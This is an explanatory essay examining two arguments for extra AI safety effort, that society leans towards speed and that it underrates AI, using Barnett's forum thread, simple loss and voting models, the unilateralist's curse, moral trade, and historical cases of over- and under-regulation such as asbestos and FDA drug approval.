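# Two arguments for extra AI safety work: that society is too keen on speed, and that it underrates AI

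## What are the two arguments, and who makes them?

AI safety is research, policy work and advocacy meant to lower the chance that artificial intelligence causes great harm. It is one of the main priorities of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many effective altruists are also longtermists, who think that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now.

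Two arguments for putting more effort into AI safety start from claims about how society treats AI. The corrective argument is that society is biased towards speed, so altruists should support safety. The neglect argument is that society underrates AI, so too little effort goes into addressing its dangers and extra effort there does more good. Critics reply that neither argument favours safety over acceleration, which is action meant to make AI more capable or widely used sooner.

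Both arguments concern marginal effort, the next unit of money or work added to what people already do. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, illustrates the idea in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* with an air force that needs both planes and pilots. Hiring more pilots does little good once the planes run out. Similarly, the value of one more safety researcher depends on what others are already doing, so an altruist can think AI safety is vital without thinking it needs another researcher.

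Safety work is also different from slowing AI down. Most of the work listed in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is not aimed at the pace of development. Examples include testing models for dangerous abilities, studying how they reach decisions, monitoring their reasoning, and auditing companies. The list also includes a pause on building larger models, with the caveat that it is hard to know when pausing would be a good idea. Some people in the field have declined to push for slower progress. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, from AI Impacts, collects reasons for this, including that the effort would be futile, that safety researchers would lose friends among the people who build AI, and that fast progress might be safer.

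### Barnett's list of guesses

Both arguments appear, in a sentence each, in a post by Matthew Barnett (2020) in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, an Effective Altruism Forum thread that he started in 2020 and kept adding to. On 3 February 2024 he asked why effective altruists had done so little to explore a case for accelerating AI. Such a case looked easy to make under total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of wellbeing. That view has no built-in preference for humans and generally favours large populations, and AI could make the population of minds very large. Barnett added that an AI takeover would replace humans with other beings, whereas an asteroid might leave nobody, so the usual argument about the horror of extinction does not apply to a takeover without further assumptions.

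He then offered twelve guesses at why effective altruists nonetheless prefer safety, later added a thirteenth, and answered nearly all of them. Several are about whose lives and values count. Effective altruists may believe that AIs will not be conscious, an assumption Barnett questioned. They may favour human values by default, on grounds that a strict utilitarian would not accept, or expect humans to be kinder than AIs with their own goals, to which Barnett replied by pointing to factory farming. They may care about the human species as such, which would be odd in a movement known for its concern for animals. They may hold an existing-people view, on which what matters most is how things go for people already alive, and fear that AI will kill those people, though Barnett thought that AI could also greatly lengthen their lives. Or they may be negative utilitarians, who give priority to preventing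 suffering and so would obstruct any technology that multiplies conscious minds. He found this last position plausible but unpopular.

Other guesses concern time and change:

- Population growth is coming anyway, so safety is the better thing to work on.
- Safety work has lasting effects because society's values will at some point lock in, while acceleration has only temporary ones.
- It would be extraordinarily bad if we all died from AI. (It would also be bad, Barnett replied, if we all died of old age while waiting for it.)
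- Change is generally bad, and AI is a gigantic change.
- Delay keeps options open. This is the guess he added later, and he objected that the same reasoning would have told people to delay the industrial revolution.

Barnett believed neither the corrective argument nor the neglect argument. He listed them to dispute them, didn't name anyone who holds them, and called everything on his list a guess.

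The replies give little evidence that he guessed right. The two with the most votes offered other explanations. Emre Kaplan wrote that the change AI brings is likely to be irreversible, so extra time to learn before making it is very valuable. Daniel Kokotajlo thought that few effective altruists are strict utilitarians, and that this alone was roughly enough to explain why more of them had not become accelerationists. One has to look elsewhere for people who make either argument in their own name.

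### The corrective argument

In Barnett's wording, most people lean towards acceleration over safety, and effective altruists who work on safety are therefore "a useful correction mechanism for society". Several steps are missing between those two claims. Written out, the argument runs:

1. If altruists make no extra effort, firms, governments and the public will develop AI at a certain pace and with a certain degree of care. This is the default response.
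2. The best pace is slower than that, or the best degree of care is higher.
3. Extra safety work would bring society closer to the best pace and degree of care.
4. Therefore altruists should put extra effort into safety.

What society will do by default and what extra safety work would achieve are empirical questions, but the claim about the best pace combines forecasts with a value judgement. Kaplan thought it far more important to raise the chance of a "utopia" by 2 percent than to reach one ten years sooner. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now, many of whom would die during those ten years, could accept every forecast behind that comparison and still reject it. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, bases his case for speed largely on what AI could do for the billions of people alive today.

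The word "biased" combines a factual claim, that people want AI soon, with a value judgment, that they want it *too* soon. A survey on its own could establish at most the factual claim.

Barnett replied in one line that he doubted people had shown an anti-safety bias towards earlier technologies, and suspected that most are, if anything, too cautious about new ones. On 25 April 2024 he discussed a version of the argument about regulation, which says that society, left alone, may regulate AI less than it should, and that advocates can nudge it closer to the best level. He rejected this version because he thought societies usually overregulate technologies, and so expected the default response to be strong already. More advocacy would then carry society further past the best level. Barnett does not dispute the form of the argument here. If the default response is too cautious, the same reasoning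 gives altruists a reason to push for speed.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, came closest to making the argument in his own name. Replying to the April post, he called AI "massively underregulated", even ignoring the problem of giving AI systems the right goals. For example, he estimated a roughly 3% chance that someone would create, within that year, an AI able to speed up AI research tenfold. He thought the damage to American interests if a foreign power stole it was enough to justify rules requiring very high security. That is a case for more care, and only indirectly for less speed. But in the February thread he had also written that delay "seems better on current margins", though he allowed that this might depend on how well one thinks safety research and policy are going.

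More people make parts of the argument than make all of it. 80,000 Hours lists reasons why developers might press on despite serious risks, including profit and the fear that a rival company or country will get there first, and concludes that nobody should be confident that humanity will take due care. An essay in TIME adds that society may lean towards speed because the payoffs to one competitor in AI can differ from the payoffs to society as a whole. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, finds it "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems are mature enough to handle the power that AI will give us. These are all claims about how society would respond by default. To reach the argument's conclusion, one also needs a view of the best pace and some reason to think that extra safety work moves society towards it.

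### The neglect argument

Barnett's version of the neglect argument is just as short: society is "massively underrating the potential for AI", and extra safety work is therefore a good idea, since so few people do it. In full:

1. Most people underrate AI. They expect it to matter less than it will.
2. Partly for that reason, few people and little money go into reducing its dangers.
3. Extra effort usually achieves more in a field where little has been done than in one where much has. Economists call this diminishing returns.
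4. The dangers of AI are grave, and work can reduce them.
5. Therefore an extra person or an extra dollar does unusually much good in AI safety.

Nearly all of this is empirical. The word "grave" involves a value judgment, since how bad a catastrophe would be depends partly on how much the lives of future people count. Going from "little effort" to "too little effort" involves another, since a small field may deserve no more effort than it gets.

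Sincere proponents of this argument are easier to find. 80,000 Hours makes most of it itself. It estimates that a few thousand people now work on major risks from AI, about as many as work for the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity. Its advice page, *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, says more bluntly that society is not ready and that the work urgently needs many more people. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, posting as leopold (2023), wrote that far fewer people work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, than an onlooker would suppose. He compared talking about AI risk to yelling about covid in February 2020. The comparison is slightly awkward for the neglect argument, because hardly anyone was ignoring covid by the end of March 2020. For that reason, one reader of the post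 on the forum LessWrong expected people to wake up to AI in the same way at least once.

Amodei is the most prominent backer of the claim that people underrate AI. He wrote in 2024 that most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad its risks could be. By January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he was worried that government, technology companies and the public were vastly underestimating what could go wrong. He sells AI, which is a reason to want further evidence for the claim.

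Other writers agree that some work is neglected but do not conclude that AI safety, as people usually understand it, should grow. In *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett (2026; not Matthew Barnett) make a narrower claim about numbers. They set aside much of the work on making current models behave well, and they say explicitly that they are not necessarily accusing anyone of a mistake. William MacAskill, whom 80,000 Hours introduced in an interview as one of the founding figures of effective altruism, wants the movement to expand well beyond traditional AI safety. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) urges it to take on areas such as the welfare of AI systems and their ability to persuade people.

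AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, also flatly denies that resources are short. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) says that effective altruism and longtermism have powerful supporters and "receive outsized resources", because they fit well with Silicon Valley's ambitions. AlgorithmWatch is talking about two schools of thought, while 80,000 Hours is talking about people working on a problem, so both could be right if the schools are well resourced and the problem is very large.

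Barnett's own answer does not dispute that society underrates AI. He asked whether this should also favour accelerating AI, and saw no obvious asymmetry between acceleration and safety. Part of the trouble is that people usually use the neglect argument to answer a different question from his. 80,000 Hours uses it to compare problems, so that a reader choosing between climate change and AI can see where an additional person would make more difference. Barnett wanted to know why someone who has already chosen AI should work on safety instead of speed. Knowing how few people work on safety isn't enough to settle that without also knowing how neglected acceleration is.

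### Too optimistic, or not optimistic enough?

Put side by side, the arguments can look inconsistent. The corrective argument sounds like a complaint that society is too optimistic about AI, and the neglect argument like a complaint that it is not optimistic enough. But "optimism" about AI can mean at least three things:

- **Liking AI:** being glad that it exists and wanting more of it.
- **Expecting much of AI:** believing that it will become very capable and change a great deal.
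- **Acting as if AI were safe:** building or using it with few precautions, whatever one feels or believes.

These do not always go together in actual people. Amodei expects an enormous amount of AI, hopes for a "fundamentally positive future", and rejects the label "doomer". He gives the risks so much attention because he thinks they are what stands in the way of that future. A critic who regards AI as overpriced autocomplete dislikes it and expects little of it, but may also see no point in elaborate safety rules because they think there is little to guard against. That critic would then be an optimist only in conduct.

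The corrective argument is that society acts as if AI were safer than it is. The neglect argument is that society expects too little of AI. Both can be true of the same society, and low expectations can even help cause it to move too fast. For example, a company might both underrate AI and build it too fast because its managers think of their next model as ordinary software. They release it quickly so that a competitor doesn't take their customers, and they skip the longer safety tests because ordinary software doesn't need them.

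But low expectations can also slow AI development, because an investor who thinks that AI will never amount to much won't fund it. The effect depends on who underrates AI and what they underrate about it. The people who build and fund AI may expect a great deal from it while voters and legislators expect little, in which case AI develops faster than the rules for it. Or everyone may see the profits clearly and miss the dangers, which is closer to the worry that Axios attributes to Amodei.

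Neither claim implies the other. Two governments that understood AI perfectly well might still race because each feared the other, so the corrective argument could succeed even if nobody underrated AI. A country that ignored AI and barely invested in it might badly neglect the dangers while developing AI too slowly, if anything. An altruist who wants to rely on both arguments therefore needs separate evidence for each.

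## When does society's bias give you a reason to push the other way?

Before acting on good evidence that society is not cautious enough about AI, someone would still need to know how large the shortfall is and who else is already trying to correct it. A small model shows why.

Suppose caution is measured on a scale where a higher number means more testing, stricter rules or a slower pace. The best level is 10, and society reaches 6 by default. The loss is the square of the gap between the actual level and the best one, so a large error does much more harm than a small one. At 6, the gap is 4 and the loss is 16. If an altruist's work adds one unit of caution, the gap shrinks to 3 and the loss to 9. The next three units reduce the loss by 5, 3 and 1, and any unit after that increases it.

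If the default is instead 12, the same unit of work takes society to 13 and raises the loss from 4 to 9. Barnett worries about this with AI regulation, because he expects the default to be past the best level already.

Nobody knows the default for certain, so suppose it is 6 with probability *p* and 12 otherwise. One unit of extra caution then does 7 units of good with probability *p* and 5 units of harm with probability 1 − *p*. It is worth adding if 7*p* > 5(1 − *p*), or *p* > 5/12 (about 42 percent). An altruist could therefore think society is slightly more likely than not to be too cautious and still have reason to add caution, because the possible shortfall is twice the possible excess.

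Bigger pushes need more confidence:

| Units of caution added | Loss if the default is 6 | Loss if the default is 12 | Better than doing nothing if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4 | |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 5/12 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 25 | 7/12 |
| 4 | 0 | 36 | 2/3 |

The table follows from a general rule. The expected gap, *g*, is the best level minus the default, averaged over the possibilities. Adding *u* units of caution changes the expected loss by *u*² − 2*ug*, so it helps only if *u* is smaller than 2*g*, and the best push is exactly *g*. In the example, *g* is 6*p* − 2, so at even odds the best push is one unit. Below *p* = 1/3, *g* is negative and a small push for speed would help, although a full unit of speed helps only when *p* is below 1/4. Between 1/4 and 5/12, a full unit in either direction does more harm than good.

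Squaring the gap treats too much caution and too little as equally bad, which many people would dispute. Someone who gives shortfalls of caution triple weight, because they share Kaplan's worry about irreversible change, should add a unit of caution if *p* is above 5/26, about 19 percent. The threshold rises to 15/22, about 68 percent, for someone who gives the triple weight to excess caution instead, because they share Barnett's concern for people who will die waiting for AI.

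### Exaggerating to move an average

In the model so far, one person can shift society's caution by a unit while everyone else's behavior stays the same. In reality, many people's demands determine the level of caution, and a lot depends on how those demands combine.

Suppose five people each ask for a level of caution and society adopts the average. Four ask for 4, and the fifth wants the outcome to be 6. If the fifth person honestly asks for 6, the average is only 4.4. To get 6, they must ask for 14, because the five requests have to add up to 30 and the other four add up to 16. *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) gives the general formula. The necessary request is the outcome you want, minus what the other votes contribute to the average, divided by your own weight. Here that is (6 − 3.2) ÷ 0.2. The smaller your weight, the more you have to exaggerate,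 so against ninety-nine people asking for 4, you would have to ask for 204.

But the others can make the same calculation. Renault and Trannoy (2003) prove in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* that when votes must stay between fixed limits, this contest has only one equilibrium outcome, one where nobody can do better by changing their own vote. Everyone who wants more than that outcome votes for the top of the scale, and everyone who wants less votes for the bottom. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the four people who asked for 4 really do want 4. The fifth person votes 10. The other four lower their votes to, say, 2.5 each, and the outcome is 4. That is worse for the fifth person than the 4.4 they would have got if everyone had voted honestly. If the scale had no limits, the votes would never settle.

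In a large group, exaggeration helps whoever has more room for it. Renault and Trannoy give an example on a scale from 0 to 1. Preferences are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 for 60 percent of people, and the other 40 percent want exactly 0.4. The average preference is 0.28, but the outcome is 0.4, because people who want 0.4 can vote as high as 1, while those who want less can't vote below 0. Something similar could happen with AI. A person who wants moderate rules can demand a total ban, but a person who wants no rules has little room to exaggerate.

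If society instead adopts the median, the middle one of the five requests, nobody gains by exaggerating. With requests of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 6, the median is 4, and it is still 4 if the last person asks for 14. Someone who wants more than the median can move it only by asking for less than the median, which moves it the wrong way. More generally, if everyone has one favourite level and likes an outcome less the further it is from that level on either side, an honest vote under the median rule never does worse than a dishonest one. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, credit this result to the economist Hervé Moulin, who published it in 1980. The drawback is that the fifth person's views have no effect here, however far they are from everyone else's.

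Real people follow the theory only in part. Puppe and Rollmann had laboratory groups of five divide a budget among three projects. Under the average rule, participants voted for extremes when it was easy to see that this would help them. Under a median rule, adjusted so that the shares added up to the budget, more votes were honest, though fewer than theory would suggest. The groups also reached better outcomes under this rule, judged by the preferences the experimenters had assigned them. Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, tested the average rule on a single scale like the one above. According to Renault and Trannoy, the experiment found no strong misrepresentation, and the outcomes fell between those of honest and strategic voting.

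AI policy follows neither rule exactly. A legislature voting on a single bill is closer to the median, since the bill passes only if the member in the middle supports it. Spending is closer to the average. Renault and Trannoy give the example of a French tax that firms must pay towards training but may direct to the schools and programmes they prefer. Small firms typically give everything to one institution, which doesn't mean they think the others deserve nothing. Likewise, a donor who wants a tenth of all AI spending to go to safety, and sees that the actual share is far lower, should give their whole donation to safety. The corrective argument is sound in this case, since someone can put all their effort into one side of a question without holding a one-sided view of it or deceiving anyone.

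Exaggerating in speech is harder to justify. An advocate might privately think that a six-month pause would be best, but tell the public that only a ten-year pause is safe, hoping to pull the average upwards. Listeners who notice will discount the advocate's next warning, and perhaps those of honest colleagues too, while listeners who don't notice will misjudge the danger in their own decisions. Other altruists may take the statement at face value when they work out how much correction society still needs, and opponents have good reason to exaggerate in return. An opening bid in a negotiation is different, provided everyone knows it is one.

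### When several groups correct the same error

If the default is again 6 and the best level is 10, and two groups notice the gap and each add four units of caution, society ends up at 14. The loss is 16, the same as if neither group had acted. With three such groups, society ends up at 18 and the loss is 64.

Each group estimated the gap correctly but left the other groups out of the default. The relevant default for any one group is what would happen without its own effort, including whatever the other groups will do. If the groups acted in turn and saw results at once, the second would find society at 10 and stop. But campaigns and laws can take years to have an effect, and until then everyone still sees the old gap. A movement whose members all read the same argument at about the same time is especially likely to make this mistake. If the three groups knew about one another, each could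 add four-thirds of a unit.

This kind of overshooting happens even when nobody misjudges anything. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a related problem that does come from misjudgment. Several people who care only about the common good could each take some step alone. Each one estimates the step's value, with some random error, and takes it if the estimate is positive. The step therefore happens whenever the highest estimate is positive, even if the average estimate is negative. In the paper's example, the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single person would wrongly go ahead about 16 percent of the time, but with four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent. Similarly, many people in the nineteenth century could have released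 rabbits into the Australian countryside, and it took only one grazier, Thomas Austin, to decide that it was a good idea.

The paper isn't about AI, but its model bears on the claim that society leans towards speed. If any one of several companies can release a dangerous system, the most optimistic company decides when that happens, and the release will tend to come too early even if every company means well. The bias reverses when everyone has a veto, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council do. If a new AI system needed the approval of five regulators, the most worried regulator would decide, and society would tend to be too cautious. To work out which way society leans on AI, we therefore need evidence about who can act alone and who can block, as well as the model.

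The curse also applies to people trying to correct society's bias. If every similar group has considered and rejected a campaign, a safety group planning it should treat those rejections as evidence against it. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", by which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They could pool their information first, or demand a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it. In one version of the model, the estimate has to exceed 0.54 when two people could act and 1 when four could. They could also take a majority vote, which in effect follows the median estimate and so limits the influence of one very enthusiastic member. The paper's slogan for this kind of deference is "comply in action, defy in thought". An altruist who followed it would still say openly that society is too lax, but would hold back from a campaign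 that most of their colleagues thought harmful.

The principle has an exception that matters for the corrective argument. Bostrom and colleagues concede that if a group is already biased against acting alone, more conformity makes the bias worse. They also say it is unclear whether following the principle would have done good in the past. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers even though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, takes this as an admission that the historical evidence counts against the paper. That slightly overstates the concession, because the paper also suggests that people remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures.

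Ordinary advocacy fits the model of the unilateralist's curse only loosely, because one advertising campaign does not settle how cautious society will be, and people who think it went too far can campaign the other way. The curse is much more relevant to acts that one person can take and nobody can undo, such as publishing dangerous research. With advocacy, the more likely problem is that two sides spend their effort opposing each other.

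### Pulling the rope sideways

Economist Robin Hanson thinks that people who want to improve policy should mostly stay out of such contests. In *Policy Tug-O-War*, an Overcoming Bias blog post that Econlib (2007) quoted, he writes that policy could change in thousands of ways, but public debate concentrates on a few, such as whether taxes should be higher or lower. He compares each of these debates to a tug-of-war. One more person pulling will barely move the rope, and has little reason to think they know better than everyone else which way it should go. Hanson recommends pulling the rope *sideways*, which means proposing changes that neither side has taken a position on. Few people will resist such changes, and because few have thought about them, there is a better chance of finding one that helps. On taxes, for instance, he would leave the overall rate alone and ask whether this year's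 tax should depend on last year's income.

The corrective argument tells altruists to take a side in the dispute over going faster or slower, which Hanson advises against. The model shows what they might gain by working on something outside that dispute. Suppose that AI companies also protect their systems from thieves less well than they should, and that this second gap is 3 units wide and adds 9 to society's loss. One unit of better security cuts the 9 to 4, a saving of 5, whether the general level of caution is 6 or 12. A unit of general caution saves 12*p* − 5 on average, where *p* is the probability that society is too lax. If the two take equal effort, general caution is the better choice only when *p* is above 5/6, or about 83 percent.

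A supporter of the corrective argument can fairly reply that Hanson's doubt about which way to pull is strongest when the only reason for pulling is one's own opinion, as it often is with taxes. The doubt is weaker when there is a known flaw in how society decides. Suppose every company would prefer a slower race but none dares to slow down first. An outsider doesn't need to be cleverer than the companies to see that they are going too fast, because the companies would say so themselves.

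The other reply is that few changes are purely sideways. Better security costs money and might delay a product, so companies may well resist it, and some of the public will see it as an indirect attempt to slow AI down. Hanson warns that readers will try to translate any proposal into the terms of the main dispute, and will suspect its author of disloyalty if they can't. Even so, much of the safety work that 80,000 Hours lists, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, is at least partly sideways, because one can favour it without knowing whether AI is moving too fast. Whether it also changes the pace is a separate empirical question.

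### Trading with the other side

Two sides that are pushing equally hard in opposite directions might agree to stop. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines two colleagues, Rebecca and Christopher. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a charity that campaigns for gun rights, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for gun control. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so if both also think well of Oxfam, each should prefer that Oxfam receive the whole $2,000. Ord calls this a moral trade, a trade that is possible only because the parties have different moral views.

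The two planned gifts don't need to be the same size. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, he could redirect $1,000 of it and still spend $9,000 on gun control. The two donors also don't need to agree about whose campaign works better. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each then thinks the two opposing $1,000 gifts together help their own side as much as a single $500 gift would. Both therefore gain from sending the $2,000 to Oxfam instead, as long as a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

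In principle, a donor who funds campaigns to slow AI and one who funds campaigns to speed it up could make the same bargain, for example by both giving to medical research instead. If their campaigns would have cancelled out, society's caution stays at 6 and the loss stays at 16, but the money now does some good elsewhere. So a moral trade can stop waste while leaving the original bias in place. The donor who wants more caution should refuse a dollar-for-dollar deal if a dollar buys more influence on their side, as it might if fewer people had worked on it. For such cases, Ord suggests that donors state their own rate of exchange, for example by offering to cancel each of their dollars against 80 cents from the other side.

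Trust is a further obstacle. Each donor has to believe that the other will redirect the money and that they would have funded the opposing campaign without the deal. A receipt can prove only the first. The exaggeration described earlier makes this harder, because a donor known for overstating their demands will have trouble convincing anyone that they were about to spend $1 million on slowing AI down. The law can also be an obstacle. In 2012 a website called Repledge planned to match Republican donors with Democratic ones and send the cancelled sums to charity, but it closed before any trades took place. Ord presumes this was because of unresolved questions about the rules on political donations.

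The biggest limit on moral trade in AI is that most of those who build it do so for profit rather than to support a cause, so they have no campaign contribution to redirect. Ord does allow for deals in which one side acts on principle and the other takes payment, as when a vegetarian pays a friend to give up meat. But anyone paying a company to slow down would have to cover the profit it expects to lose, and a rival could quickly take its place.

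## Did societies hold earlier technologies back too much or too little?

Barnett argued against pushing for more AI regulation because he believed societies usually overregulate technologies. He gave no examples of overregulation, but wrote that he found it hard to name even one technology that society clearly underregulates now. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to be different.

Greenblatt replied the same day with two examples. One was synthetic biology, in which scientists design and build genetic material or whole organisms. The other was gain-of-function research, which gives viruses and other organisms new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Barnett asked why he thought these needed more regulation, and the exchange ended there.

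Two counterexamples wouldn't refute Barnett anyway, since his claim is about what usually happens. Testing it takes a larger set of cases.

### A century of asbestos

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) covers fourteen hazards, including overfishing, asbestos, and the CFC gases that damaged the ozone layer. The agency asked experts on each hazard when the first warnings came, what people did about them, and what the consequences were.

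The first clear and credible warning about asbestos came in 1898. Britain introduced its first rules on asbestos dust in 1931, and did not ban white asbestos, the last type in common use, until 1999. The ban came too late for many people who had breathed the dust, because mesothelioma, a cancer it causes, can take decades to appear. In 2001 the agency expected many thousands of Europeans to die of it over the next fifty years. It blamed the delays in most of its case studies partly on misplaced certainty that there was no harm, and thought a lack of political will had mattered even more than a lack of trusted information.

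Asbestos would pass Barnett's test today because it is banned, and therefore not underregulated, but it would have failed for most of the twentieth century. So Barnett could be right about current rules and still be wrong about how societies respond to a technology while it is new, which is the stage that matters for AI.

But fourteen disasters can't show how often societies are too lax, because the agency mostly chose cases in which people had ignored warnings. Its editors also looked for cases of needless precaution and invited industry representatives to send in examples, but found none they considered suitable. The agency's *Introduction* to a second volume, published in 2013, acknowledges this gap, which one of the new chapters was meant to fill.

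### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

For their chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called overregulation or a needless scare, and checked each against scientific reviews, starting with those by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence had shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the activity did not pose that risk.

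Only four cases passed:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Science still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

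The other three false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, and extra corn planting in 1971 to make up for a crop disease that then did little damage.

The 1976 swine flu scare shows that knowing an alarm was false can leave us unsure whether the response was sensible. In January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and doctors identified a new strain of flu similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came. About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases of the syndrome, six of them fatal.

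Even so, Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was an overreaction, given what scientists knew and how many people a real epidemic could have killed. But one adviser had suggested a more limited precaution, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. According to the minutes, the advisory committee never really discussed the idea. In Barnett's thread, a commenter called Michael_PJ made a similar point about hindsight. He wrote that caution could have been the right attitude before the industrial revolution, even though it went well overall.

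Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm covers only risks that turned out not to exist, so their count doesn't support their broad conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. A rule that costs $10 billion and prevents one mild illness a year addresses a real risk, but most people would still call it overregulation. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, make a related point about chemicals that may cause cancer: real problems are seldom a simple choice between dangerous and harmless.

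The definition also leaves out precautions that the public takes without regulators. Vaccination rates in Britain fell during the MMR scare, but the scare doesn't count because health agencies never stopped recommending the vaccine. It supports Barnett's claim that most people are too cautious about new technologies, but not the claim that governments overregulate.

The "real risk" category may also be too large. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticised an earlier version of the count for treating uncertain risks as real. He objected to treating the worst-case assumptions regulators often make when estimating a danger as true values, and to treating a claimed statistical link between a substance and a disease as proof that the substance causes the disease. He argued that, under criteria like these, a risk that doesn't exist could count as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that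 other researchers might sort some cases differently, but remain confident that genuine false alarms are few.

A list drawn up for another purpose gives a fairer sample. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a book in which the sociologist Allan Mazur re-examined 31 public controversies over technology from 1948 to 1971. Another researcher, Edward Lawless, had compiled the list for a book published in 1977, when the truth about many of the cases was less clear. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, a false-alarm rate of 42 percent, compared with less than 5 percent in the European review. The rates differ partly because Mazur judged whether warnings were true, regardless of whether regulators had acted on them.

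Mazur's figure isn't the one we need for AI either, because a society can overreact to a true warning or ignore a false one without harm. But his count does rule out a presumption that warnings about new technologies are nearly always wrong, or nearly always right.

### Nuclear power and new drugs

Nuclear power is a familiar example of too much caution. Hansen and Tickner cite John Graham's argument that the United States in effect stopped building nuclear plants after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and so came to depend heavily on fossil fuels.

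Hansen and Tickner reply that the decline began before the accident. By September 1974, utilities had delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished plants by a year or more. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine, and from 1975 to 1978 they ordered only 11 reactors. Inflation had made borrowing for construction expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Hansen and Tickner also mention the danger of radioactive waste, and note that the cost of nuclear electricity quadrupled in the 1980s.

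The dates do show that Three Mile Island didn't start the decline. But money and caution are hard to separate here, since stricter safety rules can make a plant slower and more expensive to build, and the fourfold rise in costs came after the accident. Hansen and Tickner's own table also lists air pollution and global warming as real risks. Coal-fired power stations contribute to both, so having fewer nuclear plants adds to these harms. Hansen and Tickner never weigh those added harms when they discuss nuclear power, so they don't answer Graham's main complaint.

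Drug approval allows a more exact test. A regulator can approve a drug that doesn't work or reject one that does. The usual standard in the United States allows a 2.5 percent chance that an ineffective drug will pass its trial. In a trial of a given size, lowering that figure means rejecting more drugs that work. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) looked for the percentage that would minimise the total expected harm from both mistakes. They weighted the mistakes using US data on how much harm different diseases do.

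The best threshold depended on the disease. Pancreatic cancer is usually fatal, and assuming no existing therapy, the study's working version put the best threshold for it at 27.9 percent, more than ten times the usual 2.5 percent. A dying patient with no other treatment has much to gain from a drug that works and relatively little to lose from one that doesn't. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best threshold was below 2.5 percent. By this measure, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which applied the same standard to both diseases, was too strict about pancreatic cancer and too lax about prostate cancer.

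The economist Alex Tabarrok praised the study in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), under a subtitle calling the FDA "far too conservative". The pancreatic cancer result supports him, but the prostate cancer result doesn't. A law requiring identical tests for every AI system could likewise be too strict for software that sorts holiday photos and too lax for a system that could help someone design a virus.

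The FDA's methods may also be changing. The agency has issued draft guidance on trials that formally combine new results with what researchers knew beforehand. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports this use of prior knowledge, which could make approval easier or harder depending on what the earlier evidence showed.

### Whose losses are visible?

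Tabarrok thinks the FDA errs towards caution because newspapers can write about the people who die when it approves a bad drug, while those who die because it delays a good one go unnoticed in an "invisible graveyard". The Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours free markets, also says that fear of blame has made the FDA too cautious.

The European Environment Agency says nearly the opposite. It argues that the costs of prevention are more visible because they usually come soon and fall on identifiable people, whereas the costs of doing nothing are vaguer and come later.

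Each account fits its own examples, because we should expect too much caution where harm is quick and traceable, and too little where it is slow or hard to trace. When a patient dies soon after taking a new drug, the family has an obvious suspect, so the regulator has reason to fear approving it. When someone develops mesothelioma thirty years after working with asbestos in a factory, the managers who exposed them may be dead. Banning asbestos would have cost the factory's owners money at once, and they would have complained.

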